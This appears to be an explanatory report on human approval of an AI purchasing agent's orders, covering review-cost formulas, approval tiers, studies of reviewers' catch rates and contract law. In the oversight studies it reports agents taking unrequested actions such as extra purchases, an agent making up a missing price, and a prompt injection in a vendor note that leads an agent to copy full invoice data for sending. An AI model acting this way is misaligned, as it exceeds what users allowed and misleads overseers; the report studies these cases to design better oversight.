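| Starting assumptions | 2% | 60% | 30% | EUR 15 | about EUR 4,170 |
| The reviewer catches fewer errors | 2% | 20% | 30% | EUR 15 | EUR 12,500 |
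| The agent makes fewer errors | 0.5% | 60% | 30% | EUR 15 | about EUR 16,670 |
| A three-minute look | 2% | 20% | 30% | EUR 2 | about EUR 1,670 |

Under the starting assumptions, reviewing the EUR 6,200 bearings order saves an average of EUR 22 and costs EUR 15, so the manager should review it. Reviewing a EUR 250 order for gloves saves only EUR 0.90. If the manager catches only 20% of errors, reviewing the bearings order saves about EUR 7, which is less than the review costs. The share of errors the manager catches, d, therefore matters as much as the agent's error rate. The next section presents evidence on d.

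Requiring more reviews can reduce d. At 22 minutes each, the manufacturer's forty orders a day would take about fifteen hours to review, which is full-time work for two buyers. A single reviewer would have to spend less time on each order and would probably catch less.

The EUR 1,000 limit also looks strict under the formula. With the other inputs unchanged, a review at that value breaks even only if the agent gets about one order in twelve wrong. A strict limit still makes sense at first, because the company doesn't yet know p and each review helps to estimate it. Once the company has checked a sample of 300 orders and found no errors, p is probably below 1%, which would put the break-even value at EUR 8,330 or more.

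### Orders that need different inputs

A company that used the same inputs to decide whether a person should approve each purchase would require approval for some orders that didn't need it and let some dangerous ones through without it.

**Irreversible commitments.** A mistake might cost only 2% of the order value if the supplier takes standard bearings back for a small fee, which raises the break-even value to EUR 62,500. It can cost the full price if the supplier machines the bearings to a drawing and accepts no returns, which lowers the break-even value to EUR 1,250. The order value should also include the whole commitment. For example, a software subscription at EUR 90 a month with a three-year minimum term commits the company to EUR 3,240.

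A company that requires a person to approve irreversible purchases needs a narrow definition of "irreversible", based on the contract. For example, it could treat a purchase as reversible if the supplier accepts cancellation within two days for less than 5% of the price. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, proposes that an agent escalate to a person when its chance of success is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above the agent's spending limit. Its list of irreversible actions includes making purchases. Read literally, the rule would send every purchase to a person, and the spending limit would have no effect on purchases.

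**New suppliers.** An agent has less information about a newly approved firm, which may fail to deliver. If p is 5% and the company could lose the full price, review is worth its cost for purchases above EUR 500. The buyer has no experience with the firm either, so d may be lower than usual unless the review includes a phone call or a reference.

The formula assumes that the company can lose at most the price of the order, which is not true of safety-critical parts. Suppose the company orders a EUR 90 relief valve, which protects a tank from excess pressure, and one wrong valve in a hundred leads to damage of EUR 200,000. The expected loss from a wrong valve is then EUR 2,000, and a review saves an average of EUR 24. Using only the valve's price would put the saving at EUR 0.32. An engineer should approve this order, whatever the purchasing manager's spending authority, because the reviewer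 has to be able to recognise a wrong valve.

**One review can catch an error that would repeat across many small orders.** Suppose the agent misreads a glove supplier's new price list and then places 200 orders of EUR 250. No single order justifies a review on its own, but reviewing the first order under the new list protects EUR 50,000 of purchases and, under the starting assumptions, saves an average of EUR 180. The manufacturer should therefore review the price list change but not the later orders. IMDA describes a similar case in which an invented inventory figure causes an agent to reorder far too much or too little stock.

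Darapaneni and colleagues include the spread of errors in a formula of their own. Let a be the share of actions without review, h the expected harm from one such action before errors spread, and β the strength of the spread:

cost per action = (1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + β × a)

If errors don't spread (β is zero), the cheapest policy is to review every action when h is greater than c and none when h is smaller. If errors spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In one of the paper's examples, h is a third of c and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions, though the numbers depend on the inputs. The formula also treats all actions alike, whereas a company can do better by choosing to review the first order after each change.

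**Delay.** Waiting for approval can hold up work. The bearings aren't due for three weeks, so the 39-minute wait for the manager did no harm. Suppose instead that the conveyor has stopped, each hour costs EUR 500, and the only firm that can deliver today is one the company has never used. With a 10% chance of error and the full EUR 6,200 at stake, the review saves an average of EUR 372. It is worthwhile if the manager answers within about 43 minutes. After that, the stoppage costs more than the review saves, so an approval rule for emergencies works only if someone on call can answer quickly.

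Yanchyshyn is complaining about longer delays when he says "People can't wait three months" for new AI tools. But much of that time goes to security, legal and budget checks rather than to the final approval. In a June survey by the review site G2, which Shao cites, 39% of business software buyers named security reviews as the biggest source of delay after they had chosen a vendor. Adam Markowitz, whose company Drata sells software for these reviews, says an agent can shorten weeks of correspondence to minutes. It checks the vendor's documents against 50 to 60 requirements and quotes the passage behind each conclusion so a person can verify it. If the agent works as well as he says, a company can remove much of the delay and still have a person approve the purchase.

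**Non-financial harms.** IMDA lists biased vendor selection among the possible harms from agents. If the agent keeps rejecting small firms, they lose business they deserved, but the manufacturer may lose nothing on any order. A spending threshold can't catch this because a rejection has no order value. The company could put a price on injuries, forced labour at a supplier or the exposure of employees' personal data, but a low probability of these harms shouldn't be enough to skip approval. It is better to list in advance the purchases that carry these risks and require approval for them at any value.

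### Why order value is a poor criterion on its own

The table shows the effect of these differences across four orders, again with invented inputs. The reviewer catches 60% of errors in each case, and a review costs EUR 15.

| Order | Value | Chance of error | Share lost | Average saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, repeat order | EUR 900 | 0.5% | 10% | EUR 0.27 |
| Gloves at a contract price, returnable | EUR 12,000 | 0.5% | 5% | EUR 1.80 |
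| Bearings, approved supplier | EUR 6,200 | 2% | 30% | EUR 22.32 |
| Parts made to a drawing, new supplier | EUR 800 | 5% | 100% | EUR 24.00 |

The EUR 800 order deserves a review but the EUR 12,000 order doesn't. A EUR 1,000 threshold would flag the larger order and miss the smaller one, and no single threshold would classify all four orders correctly.

Value is still a practical criterion because software can read it from the order and an agent can't easily misstate it, whereas the chance of error is an estimate that somebody has to defend. Most of the money is also in relatively few orders. Small purchases involve 80% to 90% of a company's suppliers but only about 20% of its spending, according to Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026). Activant invests in procurement software and takes the figures from a consultancy. If 100 of the manufacturer's orders are above EUR 5,000, it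 can review them all for EUR 1,500 a year. A value limit is therefore a good backstop, as long as other criteria can send smaller orders to a person.

#### The agent's confidence as a trigger

One such criterion could be the agent's own estimate that it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that an agent with accurate estimates should escalate when its chance of being right is below:

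1 − cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error

This uses the same logic as the review formula but assumes that the reviewer catches every error. For the bearings, an error costs EUR 1,860 (30% of EUR 6,200), so the agent should escalate unless it is at least 99.2% sure of its choice. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies a junior AI model that can pass work to a senior one, allows for mistakes by the senior. At the junior's last step, the first term in the formula becomes the senior's chance of being right instead of 1. If the purchasing manager would choose correctly 99% of the time, the agent's threshold falls to 98.2%.

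Whichever formula the company uses, the agent would have to distinguish 98% accuracy from 99%, and the models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment estimated their own accuracy far less precisely than that. The researchers tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close, at 80% against an actual 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions were as much as 38 percentage points too low or 27 too high.

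The models also differed in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when its accuracy was about 53%, but for the smaller GPT-5-nano this threshold was 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Replacing one model with another can therefore sharply change the number of escalations, even if the company keeps the same instructions.

Training on worked examples helped a small Qwen model with the arithmetic. It chose correctly in nearly every case when the researchers told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but its score fell to about 84% without that information. The experiment used fairly small models and didn't involve purchases, but it suggests that a company can take error rates from its own checks of past orders and let ordinary software compare the costs. An agent should still be able to escalate an order when it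 reports low confidence, but high confidence shouldn't exempt an order from review.

### What companies have disclosed about their limits

Companies that describe their procurement agents tend to name the types of purchase that agents can handle without approval, but not the amounts. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre, reports that Walmart's AI negotiates replenishment terms without human approval for low-margin items that the company buys often. SAP quotes Christoph Menne, a partner at the consultancy apsolut, who says that some European customers have started to leave low-value purchases entirely to agents, but he doesn't say what counts as low. In an announcement carried by Food Logistics (*Fairmarkit Deploys AI Agents to Autonomously Source Tail Spend, Strategic Spend*), the vendor Fairmarkit says that its agent completes routine purchases alone,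 while people decide on risk and trade-offs in complex ones.

A manufacturer has no published limit to copy from a comparable company. The $20,000 limit in *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026), which stops an advertising agent from making a $25,000 purchase, is an illustration, and Fitzgerald's seven-figure amount is a forecast about deals in general. Companies may have a good reason not to publish their limits, since a supplier that knew the limit could price its offers just below it.

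### Dayos's three tiers, and a version for purchasing

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, gives more detail about its own IT department in a case study in IMDA's framework. Before an agent took over the department's requests, Dayos scored each type of request on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put 60% of requests in the first tier, 30% in the second and 10% in the third.

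The table sets Dayos's tiers beside an illustrative version for the manufacturer.

| Tier | Dayos's IT requests | The manufacturer's purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent acts, and people audit a sample | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Repeat orders up to EUR 1,000 from approved suppliers, at a known price and with a right of return |
| 2. The agent prepares, and a person approves | Corrections to connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Orders above EUR 1,000, the first three orders from a new supplier, the first order under a new price list, goods without a right of return, and quantities more than twice the usual |
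| 3. People do the work | Security changes, releases of new software, changes to permissions | Safety-critical parts, contracts longer than a year, and purchases that give a supplier personal data |

Dayos, which sells the platform that the agent runs on, reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It doesn't report how many requests the agent got wrong. The case shows that a company can sort its requests this way, but provides no evidence that the tiers prevent harm.

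Purchases are also harder to sort by reversibility than IT support requests. Dayos can easily reset a password again, but a supplier may already have cut the steel by the time a company tries to cancel an order. The categories can mislead even in IT. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but someone whose access is withdrawn may still remember what they read.

In Dayos's first tier, the employee who made the request, rather than an engineer, confirms the agent's proposal. The manufacturer could also have requesters confirm proposals. The maintenance engineer who asked for the bearings can confirm the part number in a few seconds and is more likely than the purchasing manager to notice a wrong size. That confirmation shouldn't replace the manager's approval on larger orders, because the engineer has little reason to question the price.

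The software should assign each order to a tier using data that the agent can't change, such as the order value, the supplier's history and a list of safety-critical part numbers that the engineers maintain. If an order fits two tiers, the stricter one applies. A EUR 90 relief valve would go to the engineers despite its low price.

Suppose this puts 8,500 of the manufacturer's yearly orders in the first tier, 1,400 in the second and 100 in the third. At EUR 15 each, second-tier approvals cost EUR 21,000 a year, compared with EUR 150,000 for reviewing every order. There are fewer than six of these approvals per working day, and they take about two hours of reading in total.

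## Do human reviewers catch the agent's errors?

The value of a human review depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches, which the manufacturer assumed to be 60% in its review formula. In experiments where people approved agents' actions, that share ranged from 14% to 76%. With the formula's other starting assumptions unchanged, the smallest order that justifies a review is about EUR 18,400 if reviewers catch 14% of errors and about EUR 3,300 if they catch 76%. None of these experiments involved purchasing managers checking their own company's orders, so the manufacturer would have to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

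### Wrong advice from an AI system

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias produces two kinds of error. People may follow wrong advice, as when the purchasing manager approves bearings of the wrong size because the agent recommended them. They may also miss a problem the system didn't flag, such as a cheaper quote that the agent left out.

Wrong AI advice can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy, even among specialists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI ratings. The researchers deliberately supplied wrong ratings in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong advice cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

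Pathologists resisted wrong advice better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They made their own estimate from a tissue sample before seeing the AI's. They then abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' figures. Time pressure did not make pathologists abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

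*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the other nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task. Some experiments therefore probably overstate the bias of a purchasing manager who knows the product and is accountable for the order. However, expertise only partly protected the radiologists, who were also doing tasks from their own work.

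Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. If rejecting an order means the manager has to compare the quotes again herself, she has a reason to approve it.

### Approving what an agent is about to do

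Approving an agent's action differs from taking advice because the agent has already done the work and the reviewer only has to click. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and small purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action allowed 40% of these unrequested actions. About a third let the agent buy a $12 travel insurance policy, and about a third let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass. Some of the approvals were probably deliberate, since 88% of this group also allowed a harmless call to the airport to confirm the flight.

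Another 35 participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. The rules gave them no extra protection because most only postponed the decision.

The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent, Claude Code. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used the comparison to justify making that check the default.

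The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, but that cannot easily explain the decline, since the stakes stayed the same throughout the session.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) report the highest catch rate, 76%, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Their 80 volunteers judged requests from an agent that handled email, documents and procurement, and half of the requests were harmful. A manager whose agent gets one order in fifty wrong has much less reason to expect an error, so she would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

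Reviewers can also miss errors while looking carefully. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with twelve people each. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. For six participants, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and made one up. Three of the six noticed. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result for 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

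### How often people approve in daily work

Most studies of human oversight use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. The available data from daily work come almost entirely from programming. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to take single actions but reject 39% of its plans, so they evidently object when they have something substantial to judge. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully.

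With experience, many users stop approving individual actions. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Intervening after an error works for a draft comparison of quotes, but it is too late for an order that the supplier has already accepted.

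Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Over the same period, people became less likely to approve human-written code in the same projects. The reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review of agents' code in their latest reviews than in their earliest.

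Approvals could have risen because the agents improved, since their makers updated them during the study. The researchers think the drop in comments points to habituation, but better code would also need fewer comments, and they did not measure code quality directly. Other research supports both explanations. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance on AI recommendations grew with repeated use. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. However, a mistake can reduce trust only if someone notices it, which is less likely when the reviewer is inattentive.

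### Telling a good agent from an inattentive reviewer

A reviewer's approval rate does not show what share of the agent's errors she catches. Suppose the purchasing manager approves 99% of the 1,400 orders a year that need her approval, and is right to reject the other 14. She caught every error if the agent got only those 14 orders wrong, but she missed 56 if it got 70 wrong.

The manufacturer can distinguish the two cases by seeding errors. It adds, say, 50 deliberately faulty orders to the reviewer's queue over the year and makes sure the ordering system cannot send them. The share she rejects is an estimate of her catch rate. Dividing her 14 genuine rejections by that rate gives an estimate of how many real errors the agent made.

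| Seeded orders rejected | Estimated catch rate | Estimated real errors | Real errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 80% | about 18 | about 4 |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | about 70 | about 56 |

The estimates are rough. If the reviewer rejects 10 of 50 seeded errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. The estimates also hold only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The best source of seeded errors is therefore the agent's own past mistakes, such as a misread delivery date, a missing quote or a bearing that is one size too large. An order for 4,000 bearings instead of 40 would test very little because it is too easy to spot.

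Reviewing 50 seeded orders a year costs EUR 750, at EUR 15 per review. The manager should know that the company runs such tests, but not which orders are fake, and the system should show her after each decision whether she missed one. The fake orders need a label in the action records so that nobody counts them as purchases. A colleague should also check some of her rejections, because a reviewer could pass every test by rejecting everything.

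### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer cannot catch an error that the approval screen doesn't show. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

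The researchers divided their participants into four groups, each with a different approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
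| The same facts, with a statement of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Moving from a full log to a summary of the consequence also looks useful, but each group had only 20 people. After statistical adjustment, the effect could range from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The summary did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Both groups approved 7 of 30 of these.

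Poor approval requests also appear in reports of real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents. In 80 of them, the user had switched approvals off or let everything through. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear.

If the approval request for the bearings reads only "Approve order for EUR 6,200?", the manager can check nothing except the amount. To catch an error in supplier triage, she needs to see the rejected EUR 5,900 and EUR 6,700 offers, with the reason for each rejection and a link to the supplier's original message.

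The reviewer also needs to know which rule stopped the order. She can then check the price and the need for the purchase if the order was above EUR 1,000, or check the firm if it was the first order from that supplier. Without the rule, she is likely to run the same check on every order.

The agent's uncertainty is harder to present. IMDA suggests adding a confidence score to the request, but these scores often don't match the model's actual accuracy, and a manager can't tell from a score of 95% what to check. Listing specific assumptions, such as "read 03/04 as 3 April" or "no freight charge found", is more useful. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 65% of wrong answers with this display and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps, though the tasks differed between displays. In their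 final study, an improved version helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before.

IMDA wants requests to be short and clear about the risk, and suggests a written justification for high-risk decisions. For the largest orders, the manufacturer could also have the manager pick a quote before seeing the agent's choice. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. This takes longer, so it suits a few orders a week better than all 1,400.

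### Override rates and response times

Singapore's framework recommends continuously tracking the override rate (the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change) and reviewers' response times to check whether oversight still works. IMDA treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping and a short response time as a possible sign of automation bias or fatigue. It also suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

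Both measures can mislead. The override rate can fall because the agent is good, even if reviewers are careful. A better screen can shorten the response time, as it did in the last row of Hossain and colleagues' results. Response time must also be measured from when the reviewer opens the request, not from when it was submitted. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours even as reviewers commented less, probably because the work waited longer in a queue.

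Fast reviews are still worth watching for. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that people who trust an AI system too much will check less, finish sooner and let more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, not with people, on short financial briefs of nine figures each. When the reviewer was told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. If people behave similarly, a vendor's claim of 99.9% accuracy could make a manager less careful.

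The share of orders a buyer changes and the time they spend on each order are best used to decide whether to look closer. Suppose one buyer changes 3% of the agent's orders and spends four minutes on each, while another changes 0.1% and spends nine seconds. The second buyer may have easier orders. Before drawing any conclusion, the manufacturer can give both buyers the same orders with planted errors and compare how many errors each one catches.

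### Reviewers who no longer know the work

How many errors a reviewer catches also depends on whether they know how to do the job. IMDA points out that agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from. A junior buyer who has never compared quotes by hand may not know that a price without freight is suspicious, and that buyer may be the purchasing manager in five years. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research in which people who had fluent AI assistance felt they understood a lot but learned the least, so staff may not notice the gap in their knowledge.

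IMDA advises companies to identify the core capabilities of each job and give people enough training and practice to keep them. The manufacturer could have its buyers handle one sourcing round in twenty, chosen at random, without the agent. Those rounds would also provide the comparison between agent and buyers that a performance review needs.

### Several agents and one manager

Reviewing takes time, and several agents may need the manager at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies how agents should share one person's attention. Its model covers questions about missing information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, but not requests for approval. An agent can sometimes find a delivery date in the records of earlier orders, but it has to ask the manager for an approval.

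In the model, each agent handles one purchase. To finish, it must get the missing detail and complete its other work, such as calculating each quote's full cost, including freight. Time passes in equal periods. In each period, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of other work, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working until she replies. If a search finds the detail first, the agent withdraws the question.

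The manager is available in any period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question at a time. Each search, interruption, answer and period of delay has a cost. The aim is to minimize the expected total cost.

Whether to search again depends on the chance of success. Let p be the probability that the records contain the detail, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches:

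chance that the next search succeeds = p × α × (1 − α)ᵏ ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − α)ᵏ)

The top of the fraction is the probability that the detail is there, that k searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The bottom is the probability that k searches fail for any reason. If p is 60% and α is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the records never contained the detail.

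Wang and colleagues work through an example with these probabilities, for an agent that has no other work left. The manager is available half the time, and the penalties are 1 for a period of delay, 1 for an answer and 0.1 for a search. If the penalty for an interruption is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8, after three. After asking, the agent should keep searching while the manager is away, until five searches have failed.

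An agent with other work to do can be better off asking the manager sooner, because it can continue that work while it waits for the reply, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from it. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask would therefore penalise some that use the manager's time well.

#### Why a fixed ranking of questions fails

Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on a question's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer always gives the manager the best order for handling a queue of questions. Their example has three purchases, a manager who is always available, and records that a single search can settle.

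| Purchase | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records contain the detail |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 compared with 6.135. If C is also waiting, she should answer B first, for 7.360 compared with 7.650, because agent A will probably find its own answer while she deals with B, leaving her free for C. A score calculated separately for each purchase would rank A and B in the same order both times, so it must be wrong once. The example shows that such a ranking can fail, but not that it fails badly, since the costs differ by only about 0.6% and 4%.

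The proposed alternative, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, first calculates what each purchase would cost if its agent had the manager to itself. For every pair of purchases, it then adds the extra cost of sharing the manager. Suppose she is available half the time, and two agents with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period both need her answer before they can continue. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a cost of 2. In each period, the policy chooses the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest estimated total cost.

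Wang and colleagues tested the method on 864 synthetic cases with three or four purchases each. On average, its cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent purchase, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. Those three rules are crude, and the average saving was only 1.1% compared with a policy that plans carefully for each agent but ignores the queue. In separate simulations, that saving grew from 2.3% with four purchases to 12.1% with 48, so the method matters most for a manager with dozens of agents.

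#### Choosing a supplier without knowing the deadline

In a case study, agents running on gpt-6.1-sol had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a time limit they had not been given. Each agent picked the current quotes from a list that also held outdated ones and drafts, then calculated the full costs. A search returned six documents, which contained the limit only if the search had succeeded. A script played the manager.

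The agents made no errors in 640 supplier choices, and they recognised all 91 successful searches and all 276 unsuccessful ones. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less than planning for each agent separately. That saving varied widely, with only ten sets of purchases per setting. When the manager was always available and searches were expensive, the policy saved nothing compared with always asking.

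The model assumes that the manager's answers are always correct, and in the script they were. Suppose she types 19 March when the engineer needs the bearings by 9 March. The agent will then choose the cheapest supplier for the wrong date, and the question will count as settled in the model. If she gives a wrong date in 4% of her answers and each mistake costs EUR 500, each question adds an average cost of EUR 20 that the model leaves out. If the records are more reliable than she is, an agent that ignores this cost will ask her too early and search the records too little.

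A long queue of questions could make the reviewer's answers worse, and each extra question would then also lead to worse decisions on other purchases. The manufacturer can measure her error rate much as it measures her catch rate, by occasionally having an agent ask her a question whose answer it already knows.

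## Who answers for what an agent buys?

Suppose a software update switches off the manufacturer's approval gate, and the agent sends the EUR 6,200 order for bearings without asking anyone. The supplier confirms it within a minute. The supplier could not have known about the agent's EUR 1,000 limit, which is recorded only in the manufacturer's systems. The next morning the purchasing manager finds the order and wants to cancel it.

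She will probably have to pay for the bearings or negotiate a cancellation. The manufacturer can then try to recover the money from the agent's vendor, but that is a separate dispute under a separate contract.

### How software makes a contract

In the United States, the main rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to enact. Every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* applies the act to purchasing agents that make mistakes.

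The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. The Massachusetts General Court enacted its version of this rule as *Automated transactions; contracts*. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The comments treat the program as a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for its results.

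The drafters had simpler software in mind, such as a stock system that reorders parts. But in their comments they anticipated programs that learn and act on their own, and left courts free to interpret the definition to account for them.

The federal E-SIGN statute also applies to interstate and foreign commerce, including in New York. Under the text published by Justia, a contract cannot lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN doesn't define when an action is attributable, so that depends on other law.

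The more recent Model Law on Automated Contracting (2025), from the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL), explicitly covers systems whose output is not fully predictable. It is a template for legislators and has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person identified by a procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have no such procedure, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to take it. An unexpected result alone does not change who the action is attributed to.

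The guide to the Model Law lists factors for identifying the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A manufacturer that rents an agent from a vendor would normally be the user under all three factors. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* that the European Commission was considering whether to adopt the UN text or issue non-binding recommendations and voluntary contract terms.

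### A limit that the supplier couldn't see

A human buyer who exceeds a spending limit the supplier doesn't know about can still commit the company to the purchase. Under the US common law of agency, the company is bound if its own conduct led the supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer had the authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If the manufacturer has let the same buyer order bearings for years, the supplier has no reason to ask about an internal limit.

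It is doubtful whether this doctrine applies to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent. On that view, the order is the manufacturer's own act, and the program's authority is irrelevant. If the supplier didn't know about the limit, the manufacturer loses whether or not the doctrine applies.

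Article 8 of the Model Law is an optional provision on unexpected actions. It would stop the supplier from relying on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it. The second condition is not met here, because forty bearings at a normal price look like any other order. If the agent had ordered 4,000 bearings for EUR 620,000 from a supplier that had only ever sold the manufacturer forty at a time, the supplier should probably have asked. An order for 400 would be much harder to judge.

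The first condition is also uncertain. The guide describes unpredictability as a distinguishing feature of AI systems. A company that knows its agent is unpredictable may struggle to argue that it could not have expected a strange order, especially if its own tests produced one.

US law reaches a similar point. The uniform act leaves most errors by electronic agents to the law of mistake, which sometimes lets a party escape a contract if the other side had reason to know of its mistake. But an order for the right bearings at the right price, sent without internal approval, may not legally count as a mistake. Virginia has a special rule for contracts about software and data, which could help with a software subscription but not with bearings. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* lets a court grant relief when the electronic agents' actions resulted from fraud or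 "electronic mistake".

Courts also have to decide whose knowledge matters when no person saw the order. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this and left it to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to deal at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. The majority judged whether the trader that profited knew of the mistake by what its programmer had known. Those programs followed fixed rules, but nobody decides in advance how a language model will respond to a particular quote, so the same approach may give no clear answer.

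#### What the manager does next

The manager can make her position worse by waiting. A company can ratify an unauthorised deal, which means approving it afterwards, through its conduct, for instance by accepting the bearings and fitting them. In a paper described by Forkast, the American Arbitration Association, which handles private disputes, warns of this danger for deals outside an agent's intended parameters. If the manufacturer wants to contest the order, it should object in writing at once and leave the boxes unopened.

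The manufacturer could have improved its chances by agreeing on a checking procedure with regular suppliers. Suppose both sides agree that the supplier will confirm any order above 100 bearings with a named buyer. The agent orders 400 instead of 40, and the supplier ships them without confirming. Under section 10 of the uniform act, the manufacturer can avoid the order if it followed the procedure itself and the supplier would have caught the error had it done so too.

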